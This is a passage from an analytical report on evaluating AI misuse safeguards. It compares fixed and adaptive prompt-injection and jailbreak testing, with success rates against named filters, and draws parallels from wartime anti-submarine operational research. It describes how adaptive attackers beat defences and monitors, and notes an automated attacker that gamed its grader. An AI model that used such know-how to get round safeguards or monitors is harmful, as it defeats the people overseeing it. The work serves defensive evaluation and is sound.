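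| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, so it could not show whether any of the defences helped. The adaptive search showed that Spotlighting reduced successful attacks from 75 to 47 per cent, a real improvement that the fixed test had missed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fixed attack gave PIGuard and MELON the same perfect score, although adapted attacks succeeded considerably more often against MELON. (The Protect AI figures leave out some tasks that the defence made impossible, so they are not strictly comparable with the others.)

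Some of the difference between the columns comes from the number of attempts rather than adaptation. An attacker with 800 tries would do better than one with a single template even if it learned nothing from the replies.

### Fifteen rounds instead of one

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICML, describes a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks an agent run by another. The attacker sees the defender's earlier replies and can change its approach, while the defender starts each round afresh. Between 0 and 1 per cent of attacks succeeded in the first round. With 15 rounds, the success rates were 8.3 to 19.0 per cent in the conference version of the paper and 7.9 to 16.8 per cent in another version from July 2026.

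Persistence alone could explain much of this increase. If each round had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 rounds would be

1 − 0.99^15 = 0.14,

or 14 per cent, with no learning at all. To separate the two effects, testers can give a second attacker the same 15 attempts but hide the defender's replies. Jain and colleagues ran controls on the attacker's history and replayed frozen attacks to examine how such choices affect the results.

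The longer test can detect differences that would not show up in a test where attacks almost never succeed. On six of the scenarios, adding one paragraph about provenance, meaning where a piece of information comes from, cut successful attacks from 110 to 70 out of 270. The longer test also revealed weaknesses that the overall averages hid. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.3 per cent of all contests and GPT-5.4 in 11.1 per cent, a gap too small to show which model resists attacks better. But in one scenario they beat Opus 60 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide, at 36 to 80 per cent for Opus and 1 to 30 per cent for GPT-5.4, but did not overlap. For an attacker who can choose the task, the 60 per cent matters more than the average.

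### Knowledge and feedback

Adaptive testing is older than today's chatbots. Researchers found that tiny changes to a picture could make an image-recognition program misidentify it, and many proposed defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defined an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, the attacker has to study the new version before the next test.

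Many researchers adopted this standard but applied it poorly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke 13 defences whose developers had already tried to test them adaptively. They also suggested comparing an attack designed with knowledge of the defence to one designed without it, since the informed attack should almost always do much better. If the two do equally well, as happened with one defence they examined, the informed attack is probably badly designed.

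Nasr and colleagues tested their search against MELON running with the model Llama 3.3 70B. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time when it had no information about how MELON worked and 95 per cent of the time when it had a full description. Keeping the design secret would therefore have stopped some attacks but not most. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says that, to avoid depending on secrecy, it used attacks that account for the defence. A developer could also run the test with an uninformed attacker. The gap between the results shows how much protection would disappear if the design leaked.

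The feedback attackers get can matter as much as what they know. If a filter returns a confidence score, an attacker can see which of two failed attempts came closer, which a plain refusal doesn't show. Nasr and colleagues note that an automated search becomes essentially random when its only feedback is success or failure. Their tests of filters gave the attacker both the filter's verdict and confidence score. An attacker who sees only refusals might need many more attempts, so testers should repeat the test with less feedback before applying the result to ordinary users.

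| Test | Attacker | Feedback | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, random attacks | Program combining known techniques | None | 1,000 attacks |
| Jain and colleagues | Language model | Defender's earlier replies | 15 rounds |
| Nasr and colleagues, automated search | Language model | Replies and scores | 800 queries per scenario |
| Nasr and colleagues, competition | More than 500 people | The agent's reasoning and actions, live | $20,000 in prizes |

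### Skill

For FAR.AI's leaderboard, the program and the red-teamer worked from the same building blocks, so random and skilled choices can be compared directly. The red-teamer's attacks were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely for Gemini 3.1 Pro. One person made all the skilled attacks, and another expert might have done better or worse.

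The red-teamer mostly found the same weak areas as the program. Their rankings of the ten combinations of these two models and five kinds of harm, ordered by success rate, had a correlation of 0.93. On models like these, a cheap random test could therefore show a developer which areas need work, but it would greatly underestimate how often a skilled attacker succeeds there.

For the competition, Nasr and colleagues invited people to attack AI agents without telling them which defences, if any, were in place. The automated search also attempted 29 of the scenarios and succeeded in 69 per cent of them, while at least one person succeeded in each. But this compares a large group of people with a single run of the search. Of the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the search.

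The average success rate of all submissions would have been misleading, because it depends on who takes part and how often they submit. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 29 per cent of submissions succeeded without Spotlighting and 44 per cent with it. The defence may have made attacks easier, but the people who attempted the defended version may also have been more skilled, or may have practised on the undefended one first.

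Different attackers also succeed on different cases. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends running many attacks and recording the best one for each case. Suppose two attackers each get answers to 50 of 100 harmful requests, and 20 of these are the same. Together they get answers to 80. In the July version of their paper, Jain and colleagues found that three attacking models together produced between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone. But the three together also had three times as many contests, so a fair comparison would give the best single model the same total number.

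### Budget, stopping and scoring

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets to find out whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it took. They argue that a defence is not secure if a day's work on a cluster of ordinary processors can break it. This is a sensible standard for a defence that claims to stop every attack. But a misuse safeguard that only delays attackers can still prevent harm if many of them give up, as in the model by Clymer and colleagues. If testers record successes throughout a long test, they can report results for small computing budgets as well as large ones.

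It is hard to know when to stop testing. Most of the automated searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 of the 800 queries allowed. But when the team trained an attacking model against a defence called Data Sentinel, the model failed almost completely at first, then had a few partial successes and improved rapidly. Testers who had stopped during the early failures would have concluded that the defence worked. Results also varied considerably between runs, so several searches from different starting points may find more successful attacks than a single long search would.

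Testers should set the budget and the number of restarts before they begin. If they stop at the first jailbreak, they learn how long it took to find but not how many other weaknesses exist. Letting a developer end the test whenever the result looks good also tends to bias the result in the developer's favour.

The developer also should not be the only judge. Nasr and colleagues advise people who design a defence to spend time attacking it themselves, since they are often the best placed to find its weaknesses. But designers know what result they want, as Roberts did when he umpired his own games. Automated graders can also mislead, because an attacking program can learn to earn high scores without doing what the test was meant to measure. This happened in Nasr and colleagues' experiments, and they checked all their successful attacks by hand.

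### When fixed attacks are enough

Static tests need far fewer resources than adaptive ones. Timm and colleagues left adaptive attacks, which they defined as those that repeatedly query the target and change in response, out of their leaderboard. A program that rewrites a prompt once without seeing the target's answer still counted as static. They judged that a search against a live model was practical for a handful of requests but not for the 1,500 attacks and hundreds of requests in their test.

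They present the result as a minimal standard. If a model fails, it is vulnerable to techniques that other developers already know how to stop, and no adaptive test is needed to show that its safeguards are weak. Even a model that passes may still fail against an attacker who learns from its replies. Static tests are therefore a good way to find poor safeguards early and save the expensive testers for the models that pass.

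Fixed attacks also make it easier to compare versions of a model. Ten of the red-teamer's attacks were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, the newer version had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. Better testers could not have caused these differences, since the attacks stayed the same. A developer can rerun stored attacks after every update to check that an old weakness has not returned.

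A static test may be enough for a safeguard meant only to stop casual misuse, because many casual users will give up or try an attack they have seen elsewhere. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters have practical value against unsophisticated attackers, even though their attacks got past every filter they tested. For determined attackers, a low score on a static test is a reason to begin adaptive testing before deciding whether to release the model.

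The Royal Navy once based a decision on what was in effect a static test. Captain Neville Lake of Western Approaches command took the real events of March 1943 and added imaginary support groups, warships already at sea that could hurry to any convoy under attack. Lloyd and colleagues recount that Lake found the groups could reach every attacked convoy in good time and with enough fuel. Horton presented the results to the Cabinet's anti-U-boat committee on 17 March, and the navy created the groups. The U-boats in the exercise could not respond to the groups because their movements came from the record. The real U-boats continued to make attacks that often lasted several days, which gave the groups time to arrive. If they had switched to firing at once and then scattering, the groups might have come too late.

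## Judging a defence by the attacker's best reply

A defence's average score over past attacks weights each method of attack by how often it was used. If attackers can change methods, they will move towards the ones the defence stops least often, and the old average will overstate how well the defence works. McCue calls the underlying mistake the solitaire fallacy, which is treating an opponent as a natural phenomenon that does not react to the defence.

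*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a test of ten filters. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 85.3 per cent of all the prompts correctly, but only 33.8 per cent of the new prompts, those that did not come from public datasets. The reported gap between public and new prompts was 57.2 points, which implies that it got 91 per cent of the public prompts right and that only about a tenth of the prompts were new. The filter may have seen some of the public prompts in training. Two other filters had lower overall accuracy but lost only 6.5 and 9.9 points on new prompts, so they may be better choices against attackers who write their own.

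### The balanced force

In the Bay of Biscay, U-boat commanders could choose to surface by day or at night. Patrols by day alone would have pushed them to surface at night, so the analysts who planned the air offensive late in 1942 wanted what they called a balanced force, one that could search effectively at both times.

That summer, about ten Wellington bombers had flown the night patrols, each with metre-wave radar and a Leigh Light, a searchlight for the final approach. Once U-boats had search receivers, these patrols no longer made the night dangerous enough, and the force was out of balance. *Offensive Search* describes the U-boats as "quick to find and exploit any weak points" in the offensive.

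The plan relied on even the most cautious U-boat having to spend about 13 hours on the surface. The analysts' full table for the crossing also includes the speeds they assumed and a dash at 17 knots.

| Share of time on the surface | Speed on the surface (knots) | Speed submerged (knots) | Whole crossing (hours) | Hours on the surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 17 | – | 18 | 18 |
| 100% | 10 | – | 30 | 30 |
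| 50% | 10 | 4.5 | 42 | 21 |
| 20% | 10 | 2.8 | 71 | 14 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.5 | 125 | 13 |

Going faster underwater used more battery power per mile, so the boat needed more time on the surface to recharge.

A boat that crossed the Bay at 17 knots without diving spent 18 hours on the surface, less than one that stayed submerged for half of a slower crossing. But 18 hours is longer than even a December night there, so the faster boat had to make part of the crossing in daylight. A boat that stayed submerged as much as possible needed only about two and a half hours on the surface each day, and could take them all in darkness even in June. The patrols knew that it had to surface at some point each day, but couldn't know when.

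An unavoidable exposure like this is worth measuring because it sets a minimum for a defence's performance. If an hour on the surface is equally dangerous by day and by night, a commander gains nothing by surfacing at a different time, and can't cut the hours much below 13. A defence that catches attackers only when they do something optional has no such minimum. The minimum in the Bay lasted until 1944, when the Schnorchel arrived. McCue estimates that a boat with one could have crossed in about 75 hours without fully surfacing.

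People who misuse an AI model may be exposed in a similar way. However well they disguise a request, the model still has to work out the answer. Timm and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the model's reasoning and internal signals, which may reveal unsafe help even when it is hidden in the final text. They think monitoring the reasoning could have a fundamental advantage over checking only what the user sees, but they did not test this separately. A developer could test it by collecting attacks that got past the other filters and recording how many the monitor catches.

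### Dividing the flying between day and night

McCue gives a formula for balancing the force. Let F be the flying hours, W the sweep width and H the hours of daylight or darkness, with a small d for day and n for night. An hour on the surface is equally dangerous at both times when

Fd × Wd / Hd = Fn × Wn / Hn.

For June 1942 he estimates sweep widths of 13.6 miles by day and 10 by night, so 61 per cent of the flying should have been by day. By October, search receivers had reduced the widths to 6 miles by day and 3.2 by night, and only 30 per cent of the flying should have been by day. Most of this change came from longer nights, which would have lowered the share to about 37 per cent even if the sweep widths had not changed.

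The rest of the change came from the receivers, which hurt night patrols more than day patrols. Flying more at night could still make sense as a response, even though night patrols had become much less effective. If the command had moved aircraft to the daytime because they worked better then, the nights would have become even safer for U-boats.

The formula works only if the command knows the real sweep widths and can exchange day flying for night flying. An error in either width would leave one period safer for the U-boats, which could exploit the difference if they found out. The Germans switched between surfacing by day and by night, which McCue takes as a sign that they felt the pressure of a balanced force.

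### A game with two choices

A small game with invented numbers shows the value of balance. Suppose aircraft that fly only by day sight 60 per cent of the boats that surface by day and none of those that surface at night. Aircraft that fly only at night sight 40 per cent of the boats that surface at night and none of those that surface by day. If the flying is split, each sighting rate falls in proportion to the share of flying moved to the other period.

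| Flying by day : by night | Sighted if boats surface by day | Sighted if boats surface at night | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 : 0 | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 50 : 50 | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| 40 : 60 | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| 0 : 100 | 0% | 40% | 0% |

If nine boats in ten surfaced by day last month, flying only by day would have sighted 54 per cent of all boats, and the 40:60 split would have sighted 24 per cent. An analyst who compared these averages would choose to fly only by day, but the patrols would sight no boats once every boat switched to surfacing at night.

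The minimax rule is to choose the plan whose worst possible result is best. Here that is the 40:60 split. No plan can guarantee sighting more than 24 per cent of the boats, because if 40 per cent of them surface by day and 60 per cent at night, the aircraft will sight 24 per cent however the command divides the flying.

The same reasoning can help decide which patrols to improve. Suppose better equipment would make either the day or the night patrols one and a half times as effective. Improving the day patrols would raise their figure from 60 per cent to 90, but the guarantee would stay at 24 per cent until the command moved some flying to the night, and would then rise only to about 28. Improving the night patrols would raise their figure from 40 per cent to 60, and an even split would then guarantee 30. Improving the weaker night patrols is therefore better, although it adds 20 percentage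 points to their figure and the day improvement adds 30.

### Choosing at random

Morse and Kimball treat a slightly different problem, in which a side either uses a device in an encounter or does not. In what they call the definite case, a countermeasure helps whatever the enemy does, so the defenders should always use it. In the indefinite case, the countermeasure does harm if the enemy is not using the measure it was meant to defeat. The values below reproduce their solution and show how much the defenders gain in each case.

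| | Enemy does not use the measure | Enemy uses the measure |
|---|---|---|
| No countermeasure | 2 | 0 |
| Countermeasure | 1 | 3 |

If the enemy knows what the defenders will do, the defenders score 0 by never using the countermeasure and 1 by always using it. If they use it in a random half of encounters, they average 1.5 whatever the enemy does. The choice has to be random because the enemy could exploit a pattern. In the Bay, aircraft could patrol by day and by night on the same date, so a fixed division of flying between day and night was enough.

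Morse and Kimball thought that defenders should sometimes leave the safe mixture, but only when they were reasonably sure that the enemy had left its own. The enemy's safe mixture in this example is to use the measure a quarter of the time. If the enemy uses it half the time instead, defenders who always use the countermeasure will average 2.

In another of their examples, an aircraft guards a channel against a submarine that can stay submerged for only part of the way and must surface somewhere. If the aircraft always patrols the narrowest part, where it searches best, the submarine will dive there. The patrol therefore has to move at random from day to day. Within the stretch worth guarding, it should appear more often in places where it is less likely to spot a submarine.

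If the aircraft searches equally well everywhere, the chance of contact is

P × (1 − a/L),

where P is the chance of detecting a surfaced submarine at the patrol line, a is the distance the submarine can travel submerged and L is the length of the channel. With invented values of 50 per cent, 40 miles and 100 miles, the chance is 30 per cent. Only a longer submerged range, or a worse search, would reduce it.

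### Reporting the weakest part

Developers of AI models can rarely solve such a game, because they don't know every choice open to an attacker. They can still report the worst score they found alongside the average. Timm and colleagues note that attackers "search for the weakest link". They never pool requests from different domains, so a jailbreak can count as universal by working in one of the five. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80 per cent of cybersecurity requests and 10 per cent of requests in each of the other four domains. Its average is only 24 per cent, but it would work reliably for someone planning a cyberattack.

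The comparison of Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 shows why the breakdown matters. The number of expert-designed universal jailbreaks for biology fell from ten to none, but Grok 4.5 was no better in the other four domains, and the random search found more universal jailbreaks for it overall.

A developer who reported only the biology result would be describing a real improvement, since the new version would be harder to misuse for someone who needs help with biology. But an attacker willing to use a chemical weapon or explosives instead would have gained at least as many ways in. A single average over the five domains would hide both the improvement and the remaining weakness.

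Scoring each type of weapon separately sometimes makes little difference. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one company's safety tests, gives separate scores for chemical and biological safeguards on 54 models. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, in November 2026, a single attempt had a 5.7 per cent chance of success for chemical weapons and 6.2 per cent for biological ones. Averaging the two would lose almost no information, but readers can only know this because Gray Swan publishes both.

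Other scores combine quite different tests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index on December 1 that is meant to measure how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. If an index gave five tests equal weight, a model that scored 80 on all five would get the same total as one that scored 95 on four and 20 on the adversarial test. Someone choosing a model for a public service would want to know which they were getting.

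Attackers can also switch languages with little effort, since translation software is easy to find. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that safeguards tended to perform slightly worse in other languages than in English, though the difference varied with the kind of harm. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. The average difference was small, but an attacker would need only one language in which it was large.

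Results also depend on the product and settings tested. Timm and colleagues sent their attacks to each model through the developer's programming interface and did not test the models as agents. They ran the two Grok versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the highest reasoning level available, because more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak. This was a cautious way to show that these models had weaknesses, but an attacker who can select a lower level may find the same model easier to misuse. A developer looking for the worst case should therefore test lower levels too.

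Testers don't always have the resources to look for the attacker's best reply to every safeguard. When they don't, they should state which results come from weaker attacks, as Alotaibi and Ahmed did for one safeguard that they could not attack adaptively within their budget.

### Rare or unskilled attackers

A worst-case score does not reflect how many attackers there are or what they can do. A safeguard's weakest point may be one that only a few experts could find, or one that gives them nothing useful. A company that always fixed the weakness with the worst score first might spend months on it while a more dangerous one remained.

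Recent proposals for grading jailbreaks address part of this problem. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating them by how much capability the attacker gains, how widely the jailbreak works and how easy it is to use. After making Claude Fable 5 available again, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework it had developed with partners.

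The weakest part of a defence can depend on how much harm a successful attack would do. Suppose attacks succeed 2 per cent of the time in one domain, where a success would do 100 units of harm, and 20 per cent of the time in another, where it would do 5. Attacks succeed more often in the second domain, but the expected harm per attempt is 2 units in the first and 1 in the second. A developer should therefore compare domains by harm as well as by success rate.

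Past popularity is a much less reliable weight than severity. An attacker can't make a weapon more destructive by choosing a different language or product, but can easily choose a language or product that few attackers used last year. The skill an attack requires falls in between, because finding a jailbreak may take an expert, but once the expert publishes it, non-experts may be able to use it.

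Chance also distorts worst-case scores more than averages. Suppose a model gives harmful help 5 per cent of the time in each of 20 languages, and testers try 40 requests in each. There is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one language will show a rate of 12.5 per cent or more, even though all 20 are equally safe. Testers should retest the worst-scoring language with new requests before reporting it as a weakness.

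Guarding against the best reply also has a disadvantage when the attackers don't make that reply. In the game with invented numbers, the balanced force sights 36 percentage points fewer boats than all-day flying for as long as the boats surface by day. All-day flying could be the better plan if the boats were slow to switch and the command was quick to respond. Suppose the boats take m months to switch, and the command then takes n months to notice and rebalance. All-day flying sights an average of 60 × m/(m + n) per cent of boats over that time, which is more than the balanced force's 24 per cent if m is more than two-thirds of n. A command that needs three months to respond would therefore gain from all-day flying only if the boats took more than two months to switch.

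McCue similarly rejects what he calls the fallacy of the second-to-last move, the belief that no innovation is worth making because the enemy will eventually counter it. He argues that the Bay offensive showed that a series of temporary advantages can be as useful as a permanent one. For the same reason, a filter that stops only the currently popular jailbreak can be worth installing if the AI company can replace it soon after attackers move on.

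## Finding out whether real attackers have adapted

An AI company can replace a filter in time only if it notices that attackers have changed their methods. The first sign is usually a fall in the number of attacks it catches, but chance, the season or a fault in the company's own system can produce the same fall. Early in 1942, Coastal Command's No. 502 Squadron got disappointing results from its night patrols in the Bay of Biscay because of a problem with its own radar. The Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963) describes how analysts compared the average ranges at which different squadrons' radar picked up selected groups of targets, and found that the squadron's radar was considerably worse than any other installation. Within six weeks the command withdrew the squadron to re-equip it. U-boats did not yet carry search receivers,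 so an investigation of German countermeasures would have missed the cause.

### Radar off in alternate weeks

Some people suspected as early as August 1941 that U-boats had search receivers, which detect radar, because aircraft not using radar were sighting more U-boats than aircraft using it. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* describes how Coastal Command tested this in September by having aircraft off Brest switch their radar off in alternate weeks. The aircraft made 3 contacts in 528 hours with radar off and 8 in 541 hours with it on.

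Alternating the weeks was better than comparing one month with the next, because the season and the number of U-boats were much the same with radar on and off. But 11 contacts are very few. If radar made no difference, each contact would have had about an even chance of falling in a radar week, and there would have been about a 12 per cent chance of at least 8 falling in radar weeks. The crews made contacts at 2.6 times the rate with radar on, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.6 to 15.

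The trial was more useful for answering the command's question, which was whether radar was giving the aircraft away. If U-boats had been detecting the radar often enough to halve the number of contacts, a result this favourable to radar would have occurred only about 1 per cent of the time. The analysts concluded that there was no evidence that using radar was a disadvantage, and later intelligence showed that they were right.

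These calculations treat the contacts as independent, but a spell of good weather in one radar week could have produced several at once, so the true uncertainty is larger. The command would have needed about 70 contacts to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling, which would have taken more than six times as much flying.

Even a longer trial could not have ruled out a search receiver. Suppose radar lets crews find four times as many boats as they would by eye, and a receiver then lets half of those boats escape. The crews would still find twice as many with radar on as by eye, so they should leave it on even though the enemy has adapted.

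### Metox and the Trinidad patrols

The Germans introduced their first search receiver, Metox, in September 1942. Aircraft over the Bay of Biscay then sighted a much smaller share of U-boat transits, although they flew about as much as before. Records from Trinidad, where some aircraft searched with radar and others without, make it less clear that the receiver caused this drop. The last column gives the sweep rate with radar divided by the rate without it.

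| Month | Hours without radar | Contacts | Hours with radar | Contacts | Sweep rate without radar | Sweep rate with radar | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1942 | 1,511 | 11 | 851 | 6 | 526 | 507 | 1.0 |
| September | 3,326 | 8 | 1,650 | 15 | 93 | 351 | 3.8 |
| October | 1,878 | 6 | 3,164 | 21 | 120 | 248 | 2.1 |
| November | 1,016 | 0 | 3,714 | 9 | 0 | 149 | – |
| December | 3,229 | 6 | 1,200 | 2 | 106 | 95 | 0.9 |
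| January 1943 | 3,648 | 4 | 1,544 | 2 | 97 | 114 | 1.2 |
| Total | 14,608 | 35 | 12,123 | 55 | 127 | 241 | 1.9 |

Over the six months, aircraft with radar searched nearly twice as effectively as those without. More than half of the radar flying took place in October and November, so differences between months could have distorted this comparison. However, comparing the two groups within each month gives almost the same ratio, about 2.0. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* therefore found little evidence that U-boats were using receivers effectively off Trinidad.

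The monthly figures are less reassuring. From September to January, the sweep rate with radar fell by two-thirds, while the rate without it ended about where it started. This is what one would expect if more and more boats were getting Metox. If U-boats had instead become more cautious, both rates should have fallen.

But the last two months include only four radar contacts and ten others. Even if radar still doubled the contact rate, it would produce four or fewer of those 14 contacts about 18 per cent of the time. Starting the comparison in September also exaggerates the decline, because radar had no advantage in August, before Metox came into use. Between August and September, the sweep rate for aircraft not using radar fell by more than 80 per cent. No receiver could have caused that fall, because those aircraft sent out no signals to detect.

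The chapter suggests that the Metox receiver worked partly by changing crews' behaviour. In the summer of 1942, night attacks by a few aircraft with searchlights may have frightened U-boat crews in the Bay into surfacing by day, which was still much more dangerous. Metox may then have given them the confidence to return to surfacing at night. If so, Metox caused the fall in sightings, even if it was not very good at detecting radar. The U-boats off Trinidad had not switched to surfacing by day, so Metox had less effect there.

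McCue also judges that Metox did little good outside the Bay. He found no wartime attempt to adjust the patrol data for the season, although analysts had considered the season as a cause. Walton rates the receiver more highly. He says British analysts had deduced its existence by the autumn of 1942 from intelligence and from radar contacts that disappeared, and that using the older radar by day had become a disadvantage. Both views could be right, because aircrews could find U-boats by eye in daylight and so had more to lose by giving themselves away with radar. The Trinidad totals do not separate day from night.

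The Allies could sometimes check directly for a countermeasure. The Germans had fitted many U-boats with radar to warn of aircraft, and the Allies sent planes with listening equipment to areas where they knew U-boats were operating. The planes repeatedly picked up no radar signals, so analysts concluded that crews were hardly using the radar. Statements by German personnel later confirmed this.

### The Naxos scare

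By early 1943 the Allies had a radar with a shorter wavelength that Metox could not detect. Several squadrons switched their radar off completely after intelligence reports that a new receiver, Naxos, could detect it. *Employment of Search Radar in Relations to Enemy Countermeasures* compares the contacts crews made on night flights in the Bay from October 1943 to January 1944 with the number analysts expected based on earlier months. The last column here shows the difference between the expected and actual contacts.

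| Aircraft | Expected contacts | Sighted | Vanished after radar contact | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellingtons | 62 | 15 | 23 | 24 |
| Halifaxes | 32 | 18 | 15 | −1 |
| Liberators with searchlights | 30 | 12 | 14 | 4 |
| Liberators without searchlights | 25 | 1 | 13 | 11 |
| Total | 149 | 46 | 65 | 38 |

The crews sighted 31 per cent of the expected U-boats. Another 44 per cent appeared on radar but vanished before anyone saw them, and the remaining 25 per cent never appeared on radar. Naxos could therefore have prevented at most 69 per cent of sightings. The analysts estimated the average loss of sightings, across day and night and all areas, at perhaps 25 to 50 per cent.

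Even the 69 per cent figure assumes that Naxos caused the whole shortfall. By then U-boats were staying submerged as much as they could, so some of the missing boats may never have surfaced within reach of the patrols. The Halifaxes and Wellingtons carried the same type of radar, yet the Halifaxes made slightly more contacts than expected while the Wellingtons fell 39 per cent short. Naxos alone could not explain that gap, which could reflect differences in crews, patrol areas or the expected numbers. The Liberators without searchlights did badly, probably because their crews lacked experience.

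Switching the radar off would have made sense only if crews could find more U-boats without it. If Naxos prevented 69 per cent of sightings, radar was still worth using as long as it would have found at least 3.2 times as many boats without Naxos as crews could find by eye. If Naxos prevented 50 per cent, radar needed to find only twice as many. The new radar's sweep rate was several times that of visual search under most conditions, so the analysts considered it essential to keep the radar on. Even when a contact vanished, the radar had usually forced a U-boat to dive.

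The squadrons had overrated Naxos. The first sets were crude portable units that U-boat crews carried up through the conning tower. Prisoners estimated their range at 8 to 10 miles, and the Germans did not use them consistently. The Allies also worked on Vixen, a device that gradually weakened the radar signal during an approach so that the U-boat would not realise an aircraft was closing in. Vixen needed a first contact at 15 miles or more, which aircrews got less than half the time, and it arrived too late to prove useful. Switching the radar off could also make the fear of Naxos seem justified, because contacts would then fall whether or not U-boats were using it.

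Analysts also needed to know how many of the vanished contacts had really been U-boats, since fish, other aircraft and poor tracking could produce them too. The Air Ministry history explains how Coastal Command's analysts estimated this in the autumn of 1943. False contacts should depend only on the amount of flying, while real ones should also increase with the number of surfaced U-boats. They used the formula

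K = aE/1,000 + b,

where K is the number of contacts per 1,000 flying hours, including those that vanished, a is the sweep rate, E is the number of surfaced U-boats per million square miles and b is the number of false contacts per 1,000 hours.

Suppose crews made 14 contacts per 1,000 hours when E was 20, and 6.5 when it was 5. The 15 extra boats brought 7.5 extra contacts, so a is 500 square miles an hour and b is 4 false contacts per 1,000 hours. False contacts would make up about 30 per cent of the total when E was 20 and 60 per cent when it was 5. For the new radar, the analysts used only data up to September 1943, because intelligence indicated that the Germans had introduced a receiver in October, and the receiver would have changed a.

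### Codebreaking as a hidden cause

All these comparisons could still go wrong if something the analysts didn't know about affected one group more than another, as codebreaking did. The Operations Evaluation Group's *Evaluation of the Role of Decryption Intelligence in the Operational Phase*, a top-secret study by the postwar successor to Philip Morse's wartime group, explains that the data given to the wartime analysts did not show which information came from decoded messages. The analysts therefore calculated how many aircraft a submarine hunt required without separating hunts in which codebreakers had located the boat from those in which crews had to search for it. An analyst could easily credit radar with a contact that a decoded message had made possible.

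The study estimated the effect for the summer of 1943, when American escort carriers hunted U-boats in the mid-Atlantic. It counted a boat as exposed from the day the Allies read a message giving its position until five days after the date of that position. The Allies attacked exposed boats on 3.7 per cent of days and other boats on 2.1 per cent. They sank exposed boats on 2.0 per cent of days and others on 0.6 per cent.

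These percentages rest on only nine attacks and five sinkings of exposed boats. Even if exposure had made no difference, there would have been about a 10 per cent chance of nine or more of the 44 attacks falling on exposed boats. The comparison may also understate the value of codebreaking, because the Allies had learned from earlier messages how U-boats refuelled at sea, which helped them find boats whose current messages they could not read.

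The Germans were reading Allied messages too, which made their U-boats look better at searching than they were. The Operations Evaluation Group took convoys from July 1942 to March 1944, except the summer of 1943, and compared those the Germans had useful decoded information about with the rest. *Effects on U-Boat Performance of Intelligence from Decryption of Allied Communication* (Behrens, 1954) repeated the comparison but counted a convoy as compromised only if the U-boat command's war diary mentioned decoded information about it.

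| Study | Compromised convoys | Share U-boats contacted | Other convoys | Share U-boats contacted | Extra ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations Evaluation Group | 98 | 49% | 168 | 26% | about 100 |
| Behrens | 39 | 59% | 227 | 30% | about 60 |

Both found that U-boats contacted compromised convoys nearly twice as often. Behrens used the sweep rate against other convoys to estimate that, without decoded messages, U-boats would have made 78 contacts instead of 91 and, at 2.56 ships per contact, sunk about 199 ships instead of 263. But his group of other convoys probably included some that the Germans had read about, which would make codebreaking look less useful than it was. He thought codebreaking might have led to the loss of 100 ships.

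Neither comparison was random, because the U-boat command chose which convoys to pursue. If it preferred convoys its packs could easily reach, some of the extra contacts came from that choice rather than from the decoded messages.

The Operations Evaluation Group could not determine how many convoys had escaped because codebreakers' warnings had diverted them, since there were too few undiverted convoys for comparison. Between December 1942 and May 1943, the Allies diverted all but one of the convoys on the route at least once, sometimes because of weather or to confuse the Germans. The records rarely gave the reason for a diversion, and never allowed the group to trace a warning to codebreaking alone.

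The timing of a change can reveal a cause that totals hide. In March 1943, just after the Allies had diverted convoy HX 229, the U-boat command cancelled an order only a few hours old and sent its boats on a radically different course. American codebreakers who read the new order were convinced that the Germans had broken the Allied cipher, and they were right. That January, when Dönitz's boats missed four convoys, he had correctly inferred that the Allies had changed their routes, but he thought this was only to be expected and did not realize that they had done so because they were reading his messages.

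### What a fall in detected misuse can mean

Suppose an AI company installs a new filter, and the number of conversations its monitor flags as harmful falls from 1,000 a week to 400. Attackers may have given up, moved to another company's model, or learned to disguise their requests. The monitor may also have become worse, for example because a model update changed the style of the answers it checks.

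*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), which is about AI in scientific peer review, recommends judging safeguards partly by how people's behaviour changes after the safeguards are introduced. It warns that sophisticated users may adapt to a control while its false positives continue to affect ordinary users. A misuse filter could therefore flag fewer conversations and also stop less misuse for each false positive.

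A held-out detector and planted test accounts would help distinguish between the explanations. The held-out detector is a second detector that never blocks, warns or bans anyone, so attackers cannot learn to avoid it by trial and error. The test accounts send known attacks through the ordinary system to check whether the monitor still catches them.

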